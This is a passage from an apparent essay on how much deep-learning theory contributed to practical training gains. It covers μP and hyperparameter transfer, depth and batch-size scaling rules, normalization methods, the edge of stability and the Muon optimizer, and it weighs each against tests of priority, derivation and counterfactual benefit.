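Training changes the picture. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. The gradient of the loss with respect to W(i,j) is g(i) x(j), where g(i) is the gradient with respect to the output h(i). The weight moves against this gradient, by about −η times the sign of g(i) x(j). On the same input, the output then changes by

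Δh(i) ≈ −η · sign(g(i)) · Σ |x(j)| ≈ ±ηn

Every term in this sum has the same sign, because each weight moved in a direction that depends on the sign of its own input. The terms therefore don't cancel, and the change is proportional to n. The learning rate has to fall as 1/n to keep the change constant.

Suppose a developer finds that 0.01 is the best learning rate at width 256. A width of 8,192 is 32 times as large, so the rate for the hidden layers should be 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. If the developer kept 0.01, each step would change the output of a hidden layer about 32 times as much as it did in the small model.

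The input and output layers need different rules. The input layer of a language model, called the embedding, is a table with one row of numbers for each token. Looking up a row involves no sum over the width, so the embedding's learning rate should stay at 0.01. The output layer sums over n values, so its learning rate should fall as 1/n. Its initial weights must also be smaller than is standard, because the activations entering the layer align with its weights during training. A sum of n aligned terms stays near 1 only if each weight is about 1/n in size, which means a variance of about 1/n².

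| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate with Adam | Rate at width 8,192 after tuning to 0.01 at width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embedding) | constant | constant | 0.01 |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 0.0003 |
| Output | 1/n² | 1/n | 0.0003 |

μP makes one more change to transformers, in the attention step, where the model multiplies pairs of vectors to decide which earlier tokens matter. Standard practice divides the result by the square root of the vectors' length, and μP divides it by the length itself, again because training makes the vectors line up. The exponents also depend on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent does not rescale its gradients as Adam does, so under μP its hidden-layer rate stays constant, its input rate rises in proportion to n and its output rate falls as 1/n.

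Most developers give every layer the same learning rate, but no single rate works well for a very wide model. A rate low enough for the hidden layers barely trains the embedding, and one high enough for the embedding makes other layers unstable. Yang and colleagues therefore expected μP to reduce tuning and also to produce a better large model than the standard rules, even after a direct search for the best single rate under those rules.

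### Results on BERT and GPT-3

Yang and colleagues called their procedure μTransfer. They set up the large target model according to μP, searched for good hyperparameters on a much smaller proxy model, and copied them to the target without further tuning.

| Target model | Weights in proxy | Weights in target | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 4 million | 40 million | same as direct tuning | median score 35.33, against 35.00 for direct tuning |
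| BERT-large | 13 million | 350 million | about one pretraining run | test loss 1.683, against 1.731 for the published settings |
| GPT-3, third-largest version | 40 million | 6.7 billion | 7% of pretraining | validation loss 1.98, against 2.03 for the original settings |

In the translation experiment, the compute needed for 5 trials on the target model was enough for 64 on the proxy. For BERT, a language model that earlier developers had already tuned well, the search covered 256 combinations of settings, and its results were used for two sizes of the model. When Yang and colleagues copied settings from small to large models under the standard rules, training diverged in both experiments.

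In the GPT-3 experiment, the proxy was 168 times smaller than the target, and the entire search used about one-fourteenth of the compute needed for a single full-size trial. The resulting model performed about as well as the GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. If both were trained on the same amount of text, this is a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 2.

That figure overstates μP's benefit. Yang and colleagues discovered after the experiments that their re-run of the original settings encoded token positions differently from the μP model. The μP model also ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the lower one, and they could not afford to repeat the baseline to match. The μP model did worse than the baseline on one test that supplied several worked examples. The saving on tuning is much better established than the improvement in the final model, but standard measures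 of efficiency omit that saving because they include only the final run.

Dropout and weight decay, which developers use to limit memorization, did not transfer because their best settings depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer to deeper networks worked in most experiments, but no theory supported it, and the best initial size of the weights changed with depth.

### Extensions to depth, batch size and training length

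Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extended the method to depth. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. With L blocks,

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−α) F(h(ℓ))

where F is what the block computes, and α sets how much its contribution shrinks as the network gets deeper. Ordinary transformers don't shrink it at all. Earlier theory had narrowed the useful values of α to the range from one half to 1.

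Dey and colleagues chose between them with a version of the question about frozen features. Consider a block that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. If training changes them by small amounts δu and δv, their product changes by

u δv + v δu + δu δv

A linear approximation captures the first two terms and misses the third. To keep the total change across all L blocks constant, each weight has to change by about L^(α−1), so the third term is smaller than the others by that factor. When α is one half, the factor is one tenth in a network with 100 blocks and approaches zero as depth grows, so each block behaves more and more like its linear approximation. The factor stays the same at every depth only when α equals 1. Dey and colleagues named this choice CompleteP and added matching rules for the optimizer and normalization layers.

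They tested CompleteP on models with up to 1.9 billion weights, at 20 training tokens per weight. At the best ratio of width to depth, it needed 11.8% less compute than μP to reach the same loss (a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.13). In a very deep, narrow model with 179 layers, it needed 34.4% less (a gain of about 1.52). The smaller gain matters more to developers who can choose a model's shape, since few of them would build the 179-layer model. The scaling law behind these estimates was fitted to only three points. Still, the experiment suggests that earlier comparisons, including those of Kaplan and colleagues, put deep models at a disadvantage by training them with unsuitable hyperparameters.

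In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) disagree with Dey and colleagues about the role of α. In their experiments at Apple, learning rates transferred across depth with α at both one half and 1, and one half did slightly better in the largest model. They also point out that the code Dey and colleagues released does not follow one of the recommendations for Adam in the accompanying paper.

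They also derived rules for batch size and training length by treating training as a random process whose noise depends on both. Under these rules, the learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples and halves when the amount of training text quadruples.

With these rules in place, they tuned separate settings for 13 kinds of module, such as the embedding and the attention weights, in a model with 50 million weights. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. When they used the separate settings in a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times, which is still a substantial saving on an expensive run. Only the exponents came from theory. They found the settings themselves with an automated search, in which a small change in settings could suddenly make training diverge.

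### Why a small model is a good guide

μP is derived for networks of infinite width, but real networks have widths in the thousands. For transfer to be useful, the small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate is close to the infinite-width value. But its loss must still improve with width, or there would be no point in training a larger model. Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that such widths exist, but acknowledged that they could not explain why.

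Hayou proved part of what they had assumed, for networks without nonlinear functions. In the simplest case, the network takes one step of gradient descent on a single example with input x (a list of d numbers) and target y. At very large width, its output after the step is

f = η L y ‖x‖² / d

where L is the number of trainable layers and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. The loss is zero when f equals y, which requires η = d/(L‖x‖²). The width does not appear in this formula, so the best rate is the same for all very wide networks. At finite width n the best rate differs from it by about 1/√n. Under the standard rules the best rate falls to zero as the network widens, and under the neural tangent rules it grows without limit. Hayou also proved that the best rate converges under μP after any fixed number of steps.

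*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) shows that transfer is worthwhile only if the best learning rate converges fast enough, relative to the loss, as width grows. Suppose the loss at width n is above its infinite-width value by about n^(−p), and the best learning rate differs from its own infinite-width value by about n^(−q). The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so using the best rate from a model of width n on a much wider one adds about n^(−2q) to the wider model's loss. Transfer beats direct tuning only if 2q is greater than p, which means that the loss added by a slightly wrong rate shrinks faster than the benefit of extra width.

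The definition of μP doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate for a narrow network will suit a wider one. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network under μP on an artificial problem and found that the best learning rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. A developer who had tested only widths up to 8,192 would have had no warning of this.

Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that hyperparameters transfer in language models because a few dominant directions of change in each layer determine the best learning rate, while the remaining directions determine how much a larger model gains. If so, a small model can have the right learning rate for a larger one and still have a much higher loss. Their evidence comes from separating each training step into changes along the dominant directions and changes along all the others. In transformers of various widths, the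 dominant directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. The pattern was weaker with Muon, a newer optimizer.

Theory and practice also differ in the length of training. The original derivation assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width n goes to infinity. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* that useful transfer can survive when the number of steps also grows, as long as it grows more slowly than √n. Their network has only one trainable layer and no nonlinear functions. Developers who follow the Chinchilla rule increase the number of steps roughly in proportion to n², which is far outside the range of the proof.

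μP has even worked where its theory does not apply. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, studied models that combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process text by updating a running summary. State-space blocks violate the theory's conditions, and the standard check for a correct μP implementation failed on the hybrid models. Yet under ordinary μP the best learning rate stayed the same from width 256 to 1,024 in all seven designs they compared, while under the standard rules it shifted in all seven. Other theorists had derived special rules for state-space blocks, and under those rules the best rate drifted. The tested rates were about a factor of three apart, so small shifts would not have shown up. Even so, the simpler rule did better than the one with the more careful derivation, which suggests that the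 derivation is not the whole reason μP works.

### Other rules that transfer

The 1/n rule depends on weight changes lining up fully with the inputs. If they didn't line up at all, the terms would cancel as they do before training, and the learning rate would only have to fall as 1/√n. In the example above, the rate at width 8,192 would be 0.0018 instead of 0.0003.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured alignment during training and found the assumption about it too cautious. The team trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights, using four parameterizations and three optimizers. All four parameterizations allowed hyperparameter transfer once each kind of layer had its own learning-rate exponent. With Adam, the best combination was the standard parameterization with a learning rate that doesn't depend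 on the width n for the embedding and one proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers.

This result is evidence against the claim that μP is uniquely suited to transfer, but much weaker evidence against the reasoning behind μP, because the best-performing parameterization uses the same learning-rate exponents. It differs from μP in how it sets the initial output weights, where μP had departed from standard practice.

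Alignment is also partial in normalized transformers, which keep the length of their weight and activity vectors fixed. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) used an exponent between the two extremes, lowering the hidden-layer learning rate as n^(−3/4), which would give 0.0007 in the example. The learning rate then transferred across width somewhat better than it did under μP. It had not transferred in the original version of the design, which already included some settings that scale with model size.

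Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which parts of μP give it its advantage. They listed four differences between μP and a standard setup: the learning rate of the embedding, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial output weights and the scaling of attention. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Keeping the embedding's learning rate constant as the network widens, instead of lowering it, was alone enough to make the standard setup match μP. Lowering that rate with width in μP brought back the instability of the standard setup.

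Surprisingly, training a layer too slowly can make a network unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli do not fully explain why. They did find that timing matters. Slowing the embedding layer's training early in a run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the model had thousands of steps to recover.

The standard setup in this study already lowered every layer's learning rate as 1/n, so the comparison does not test the hidden-layer rule and shows only which of μP's other changes matter. Anyone who uses one fixed learning rate for all widths would need both rules. Kalra and Barkeshli also ran each configuration only once, on a single dataset.

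Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, may matter too. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, Kosson and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps feature learning stable over a long run and is central to transfer. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, a little weight decay made the effect of the learning rate more predictable, but their most stable setups transferred without it, and adding it did not fix the unstable ones. When training length grew with model size, weight decay made the loss of large models more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate. Seo and colleagues found that removing weight decay changed the loss of their hybrid models by at most 0.4%, though their runs were too short to test a claim about long training.

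The strongest practical challenge comes from developers who skip such theory and fit a formula to the best learning rates of small models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this with mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion weights. Its formula gives a single best rate for all layers, which falls by about 14% when the number of weights doubles and by about 22% when the training text doubles.

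They compared this with an extended version of μTransfer on models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Both models did better with the fitted learning rate. After a final stage of training on higher-quality text, the smaller model scored 43.5% on the MMLU exam questions with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μTransfer. On a Chinese equivalent, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with μTransfer.

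Zhou and colleagues attribute this to newer designs. Their models normalize the vectors that the attention step multiplies, which stops the attention scores from growing with width. When they left this normalization out of the calculation, the growth that Yang and colleagues described returned. They also tuned four kinds of module separately and gained almost nothing, which seems to contradict the Apple result. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the same kind of normalization but tuned many more settings jointly, so both findings may be correct. The comparison with μTransfer also depended on the added rule for training length, so a fault in that rule could explain part of the gap.

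### How much credit the theory deserves

μP passes the test of priority, since Yang and Hu worked out the scaling rules before anyone used them to tune a large model. It also passes the derivation test better than most results in the field could. A reader who knows how Adam works and wants features to change equally at every width can derive the 1/n rule in a few lines, and the constant rate for the embedding follows from the same argument. Theory did not establish that a network of width 256 would be wide enough to tune on. That was an experimental discovery, and its explanation is still incomplete.

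The counterfactual test is harder to judge. Common software still gives all layers the same learning rate by default, which suggests that trial and error would not soon have produced separate rules for each layer. Simply copying settings also failed with BERT and translation. But Zhou and colleagues note that Kaplan and colleagues had already related the learning rate to model size in 2020, and fitted formulas have since done as well as μP or better. Without the theory, a developer would probably have paid more for tuning and used somewhat worse settings for a few years. The spillover is therefore real, but much smaller than the GPT-3 result suggests.

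It is unclear how widely developers use μP for their main models. Zhou and colleagues call μTransfer widely adopted. Dey and colleagues, several of whom work at the chip maker Cerebras, wrote that they planned to train large, state-of-the-art language models with CompleteP. Researchers at Apple and Meta have published variants, though this is not evidence that the companies' products depend on them. Seo and colleagues report that developers of hybrid models mostly have not used μTransfer. Nvidia tuned its Nemotron-H models separately at each size, and the developers of Falcon-H1 tuned 35 multipliers for individual components, mainly to keep training stable.

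An output filter would first have had difficulty recognizing that this research could make training cheaper. A paper on whether infinitely wide networks have frozen features looks like pure mathematics, and an operator in 2020 would have had little reason to expect cheaper language models from it. Withholding only the table of learning rates would have achieved almost nothing, because the released explanation implies it, and would have denied the table to safety researchers who want their small experiments to hold for large models. The separate settings for 13 kinds of module can't be derived from the theory, but anyone with the compute to train many models of 50 million weights could search for them again.

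## Optimizers and normalization: gains before and after the explanation

μP began as an explanation and became a recipe, but other standard parts of training have different histories. Batch normalization arrived with an explanation that turned out to be wrong. Engineers moved layer normalization to a better position before anyone had analysed why it helped. The most accurate account of how gradient descent behaves has not led to a widely used method, and the optimizer Muon came from a theoretical idea that may not be the reason it works.

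### Batch normalization

Normalization rescales the activity inside a network during training so that its size stays controlled. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the version that made the technique standard. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's values on all the examples in a batch and computes

x̂ = (x − mean) / (standard deviation), then y = γx̂ + β

The network learns γ and β, so it can restore any scale and offset. If a unit's values on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the layer's weights double, the raw values become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalized ones don't change.

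Batch normalization let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. Adding it alone cut the steps by a little more than half. The rest of the reduction came from a learning rate five times as high, which would not have worked in the original network, and a few smaller changes.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that training is slow because each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers below it learn, an effect they called internal covariate shift. Researchers had known since the 1990s that a network trains faster when its inputs have a mean of zero and equal variances. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that normalizing each layer's inputs should help in the same way, since each layer is in effect a small network fed by the layers below.

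Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, which made each layer's inputs less stable than in the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

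The original explanation could still hold if the mean and variance of the inputs are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when only the layers before it were updated. Batch normalization left this change about the same or made it larger. A 25-layer network without nonlinear functions showed almost no change when trained without batch normalization. With batch normalization, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, yet the network learned much better.

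Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. When they moved the weights different distances along the gradient early in training, the gradient changed nearly 100 times as much in the network without normalization. With normalization, a developer can therefore take larger steps and still rely on the gradient. Other normalization methods, which don't stabilize the distribution of inputs, smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much.

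This evidence is stronger against the old explanation than for the new one, because smoothness could accompany faster training without being its only cause. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead argues that normalization helps because it lets a network learn the length and direction of its weights separately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that internal covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation, but adds that thousands of equally vague claims appear in machine learning papers every year.

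Batch normalization passes the derivation test because its recipe follows from the argument about shifting inputs. It also passes the priority test if the argument came first, as Ioffe and Szegedy present it. But the argument was largely wrong, so a false explanation can lead to a large gain. This one drew on a real regularity from earlier experiments. The better explanation came three years later, when batch normalization was already in most deep learning models and engineers had already developed several alternatives, so it didn't lead to any of these methods.

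### Where to put layer normalization

Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which normalizes the vector for each token on its own and doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The original transformer applied it after adding each block's output to the running total. Later designs apply it to the block's input instead:

After the block: x(ℓ+1) = LN(x(ℓ) + F(x(ℓ)))

Before the block: x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + F(LN(x(ℓ)))

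Here LN is layer normalization, x(ℓ) is the running total before block ℓ, and F is what the block computes. The original arrangement needs a warmup phase for the learning rate. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, trained such a model to translate German into English. It scored about 34 on a standard measure of translation quality when they used warmup and 8.45 when they didn't. With a short warmup of 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

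An analysis of the gradients at the start of training showed why the placement of normalization affects stability. Each block adds its output to a running total. When normalization comes before each block, nothing resets this total, so the independent contributions of L blocks make it grow to about √L times its original size. A final normalization layer divides by that size, which makes the gradients near the output smaller by the same factor, or about 5 in a network with 24 blocks. When normalization comes after each block, it resets the total every time, and the gradients near the output stay large however deep the network is. Multiplying these large gradients by a high learning rate makes the early steps unstable.

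Xiong and colleagues predicted that models with normalization before the block could train without warmup, and confirmed this on translation and on BERT. These models reached comparable results in less training time. But several systems already put normalization before the block because engineers had found that it made deep models easier to train, so the change of position fails the test of priority. Removing warmup passes the derivation test, though another group found by experiment at about the same time that models could train without it.

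Developers still use warmup. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models with normalization before each block and found that a longer warmup lowered the loss and made models, especially larger ones, less sensitive to the learning rate. An analysis of a network's first step was a poor guide to the rest of the run. The explanation for that first step is also disputed. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) found that gradients vanish only in the decoder, one half of the original design. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival account, in which training is unstable because the original arrangement makes a network's output too sensitive to small changes in its blocks, and gradient size is not the direct cause.

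### Attention scores that grow too large

In the attention step, a transformer multiplies a query vector q by a key vector k for each earlier token. The score is

z = q·k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The model then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If training doubles the size of both queries and keys, the scores become 8 and 4 and the weights 0.98 and 0.02. If it triples them, the first token gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

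Engineers at Google ran into this problem in 2023 while training an image model with 22 billion weights. They fixed it by normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them, as Zhou and colleagues' models also do. Wortsman and colleagues then reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. With query-key normalization, models trained stably over a thousandfold range of learning rates, and one with 1.2 billion weights trained at a rate of 0.3. μP kept the best learning rate constant across widths, but high rates still required the fix. Wortsman and colleagues also extrapolated the growth of the scores in smaller models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a rate of 0.01, and an experiment confirmed it.

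Engineers still rely on this diagnosis. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data, reports that attention scores grew in longer runs and larger models until the loss suddenly jumped. Query-key normalization helped, but the learned multipliers that usually follow it kept growing and brought back part of the problem, so the developers removed them.

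Query-key normalization passes all three tests, but only modestly. Someone who has measured runaway scores can write down the remedy at once, and without the diagnosis an engineer would probably have lowered the learning rate and accepted slower training. But researchers had already published a version for translation models in 2020, for other reasons, so trial and error might have led to it anyway. The gain is also hard to express as a factor of compute, since the method mainly keeps expensive runs from failing.

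### Networks without normalization

Researchers have also tried to remove normalization layers while keeping their benefits. Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind plotted how the size of the signal changed from layer to layer in image classifiers and used the plots to design networks that kept that size steady without normalization. In 2021, after they added a rule limiting unusually large gradients, one of these networks matched the accuracy of a leading classifier and trained up to 8.7 times faster. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the figure does not measure how much normalization slows training.

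*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) started from a simpler observation. When its authors plotted the outputs of trained normalization layers against their inputs, they saw an S-shaped curve similar to the tanh function, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at both ends. They replaced each normalization layer with

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where the network learns α, γ and β. The name is short for Dynamic Tanh. The function treats each number separately, so it doesn't have to compute a mean or variance.

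A theoretical derivation came afterwards, in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025). The reason for an S-shape is easy to see in a common simplified form of layer normalization, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the vector. If the vector has n entries and the squares of all the entries except x add up to R, the output for x is

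y = √n · x / √(x² + R)

When x is small compared with √R, y is nearly proportional to x. When x is very large, y levels off at √n. Treating R as a constant gives an S-shaped function that acts on x alone. This function resembles tanh but isn't identical to it, and the paper finds that it imitates normalization better than tanh does for extreme values.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports the next improvement, which came from a large-scale search of S-shaped functions, guided by a study of which properties matter. The best was the error function, which has the shape of a bell curve's cumulative probability. It beat both Dynamic Tanh and standard normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences, mainly because networks using it generalized better.

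Dynamic Tanh passes the derivation test only if a description of what normalization layers do counts as an explanation. The mathematical account fails the test of priority because it came after the method. An output filter that withheld the mathematics but released the plots would not have kept the method secret, since anyone who saw the plots could have guessed it.

### The edge of stability

The theory of gradient descent has the opposite problem: it is accurate, but nobody seems to have turned it into a better way to train large models. It concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. (In mathematical terms, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.) For a loss of ½Sx², where S is the sharpness and η the learning rate, each step of gradient descent gives

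x(new) = (1 − ηS) x(old)

If S is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a sharpness of 190, x still changes sign at every step but shrinks by 10% each time, while at 210 it grows by 10%.

Experiments published in 2021 showed that successful training does not stay below this threshold, although traditional theory had assumed it must. Sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. At that point the weights start to oscillate, and the loss goes up for a while. Then the sharpness falls, the oscillations die down, and the cycle starts again. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

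Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an earlier explanation of why the sharpness falls. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w in the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x away from it. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term produces the oscillation and averages out, because x is positive as often as negative. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the oscillations grow. Averaging over time gives a smooth path, which they call a central flow:

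dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². Its value follows from the requirement that the sharpness stay at 2/η:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how fast ordinary descent would raise the sharpness, so the penalty is just strong enough to cancel that rise. The formula contains no constants fitted to the training run. In tests on several kinds of small network, the flow stayed close to the averaged path of the real weights for thousands of steps, while the traditional approximation, which has no penalty, moved away from it.

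The same method also explains how adaptive optimizers such as Adam behave. Cohen and colleagues found that these optimizers adjust their steps to the curvature and also move towards regions of low curvature, where they can take larger steps. Methods that compute curvature explicitly have failed to beat them, possibly because the oscillations already provide that information.

This is one of the most precise theories in the field, but it has been tested only in a restricted setting. It covers training on the whole dataset at once, without momentum (a running average of past gradients), and simulating the flow is practical only for small networks. It becomes less accurate at very high learning rates and in networks with non-smooth components. Cohen and colleagues leave the design of new optimizers to future work. Two follow-up papers also describe training but don't speed it up. *Edge Flow*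 (2026) adds to the model the delay between rising sharpness and growing oscillations, which the central flow averages out. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the choice of optimizer affects the loss and sharpness mainly near the edge of stability, and that the problem determines the path up to that point.

So the three tests can't be applied to the edge of stability, because it has produced no gain. Developers had already found good learning rates by tuning, so they were training at the edge, and benefiting from it, before anyone described it. An output filter could have released this work at little apparent risk. No one has turned it into a training recipe in five years, but someone still might, and the obvious thing to try would be an optimizer designed to seek out low curvature.

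### How many examples to use in each step

A developer with more processors can train faster by increasing the batch size, because the processors can split the batch between them. Beyond a certain batch size, extra examples stop helping. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed how to estimate that size from the noise in the gradient.

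The gradient from a batch of B examples is the true gradient G plus random noise, whose variance falls as 1/B. If the learning rate is tuned for each batch size, the improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL(max) / (1 + B(noise)/B)

where ΔL(max) is the improvement from a step with no noise. A simple estimate of B(noise), the gradient noise scale, is the total variance of the gradients on single examples divided by the squared length of G. With batches much smaller than this, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. With much larger batches, doubling adds almost nothing.

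The number of steps needed is therefore S = S(min)(1 + B(noise)/B), and the number of examples is E = BS = E(min)(1 + B/B(noise)). Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying removes the batch size:

(S/S(min) − 1)(E/E(min) − 1) = 1

S(min) is the smallest possible number of steps, and E(min) is the smallest possible number of examples. The critical batch size is E(min)/S(min), which in this simple model equals the noise scale.

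| Batch size | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

Compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples, so a developer who trains at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute but finishes much sooner. A batch ten times that size would almost halve the training time again, but would use 5.5 times as much compute.

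The noise scale predicted the useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude for tasks from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rose as the loss fell, so large batches are more useful late in training. Kaplan and colleagues applied the formula to language models in their scaling-law paper and estimated a critical batch size of about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3.

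This measurement passes the derivation test because the advice follows from the formula. It is less clear that the explanation came before the gain, since engineers had already trained image classifiers on batches of thousands of examples. They could also have found the limit by trying several batch sizes, as other researchers did at the time. The benefit was fewer trials and a better decision about how many processors to buy. The standard measure, compute-equivalent gain, would miss most of this capability spillover because it doesn't count how long a run takes, which matters a great deal to a company in a race.

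### From Shampoo to Muon

Adam adjusts every weight separately, but the weights of a layer form a matrix. So does their gradient G, which can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

This singular value decomposition breaks the gradient into separate directions. Each column of V is a pattern in the layer's input, the matching column of U is a pattern in its output, and the matching singular value on the diagonal of S is the strength of that pair.

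Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, asked what is left if Shampoo uses only the current gradient. Its update is then

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = U S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) Vᵀ = UVᵀ

The singular values cancel, so the update keeps all the gradient's directions but gives them equal strength. If G is square and invertible, the update is an orthogonal matrix.

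Bernstein and Newhouse interpreted this as steepest descent, which depends on how the size of a weight change is measured. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, measures how much the change could alter the layer's output for an input of fixed length. Among all updates with the same spectral norm, UVᵀ is the direction that reduces the loss fastest in a linear approximation. Later work on μP uses the same norm to specify how large weights and updates should be.

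Keller Jordan and colleagues, including Bernstein and Newhouse, turned the idea into Muon later in 2024. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients and makes that average orthogonal. Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon instead repeats a short formula made only of matrix multiplications, which run very fast on AI chips. The formula changes each singular value s to

s(new) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

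Suppose a gradient has two directions with singular values of 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. An exactly orthogonal update turns both values into 1, so the steps are the same size. In practice, Muon first scales the matrix down so the values are about 1 and 0.01, then applies the formula five times. The smaller value goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.118, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70, and the larger one also ends at about 0.70. The learning rate compensates for the difference between 0.70 and 1.

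This example also exposes a weakness in the steepest-descent argument. If the largest step in any direction is η, Muon's predicted reduction in the loss is (10 + 0.1)η = 10.1η. Plain gradient descent, scaled to the same largest step, would give 10.001η, which is only about 1% less. The difference is bigger for real gradients, which have hundreds of small singular values, but the argument alone doesn't explain why progress in the weak directions should matter so much. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that Adam is also approximately steepest descent, under a different norm, and the theory doesn't explain why the spectral norm should be better.

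### How much faster Muon is

Jordan and colleagues used Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and improved the record by a factor of 1.35. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then reported a larger gain in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). Its scaling-law experiments indicated that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, with about 52% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. Moonshot had to add weight decay to Muon and adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. It then used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens.

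Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found smaller gains in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They compared ten optimizers, tuned each one carefully, and trained models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. The best optimizers all used matrices, as Muon does. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times in the largest. Wen and colleagues attributed many earlier claims of larger gains to poorly tuned baselines, and showed that changing only the learning rate in a published GPT-3 recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a small model.

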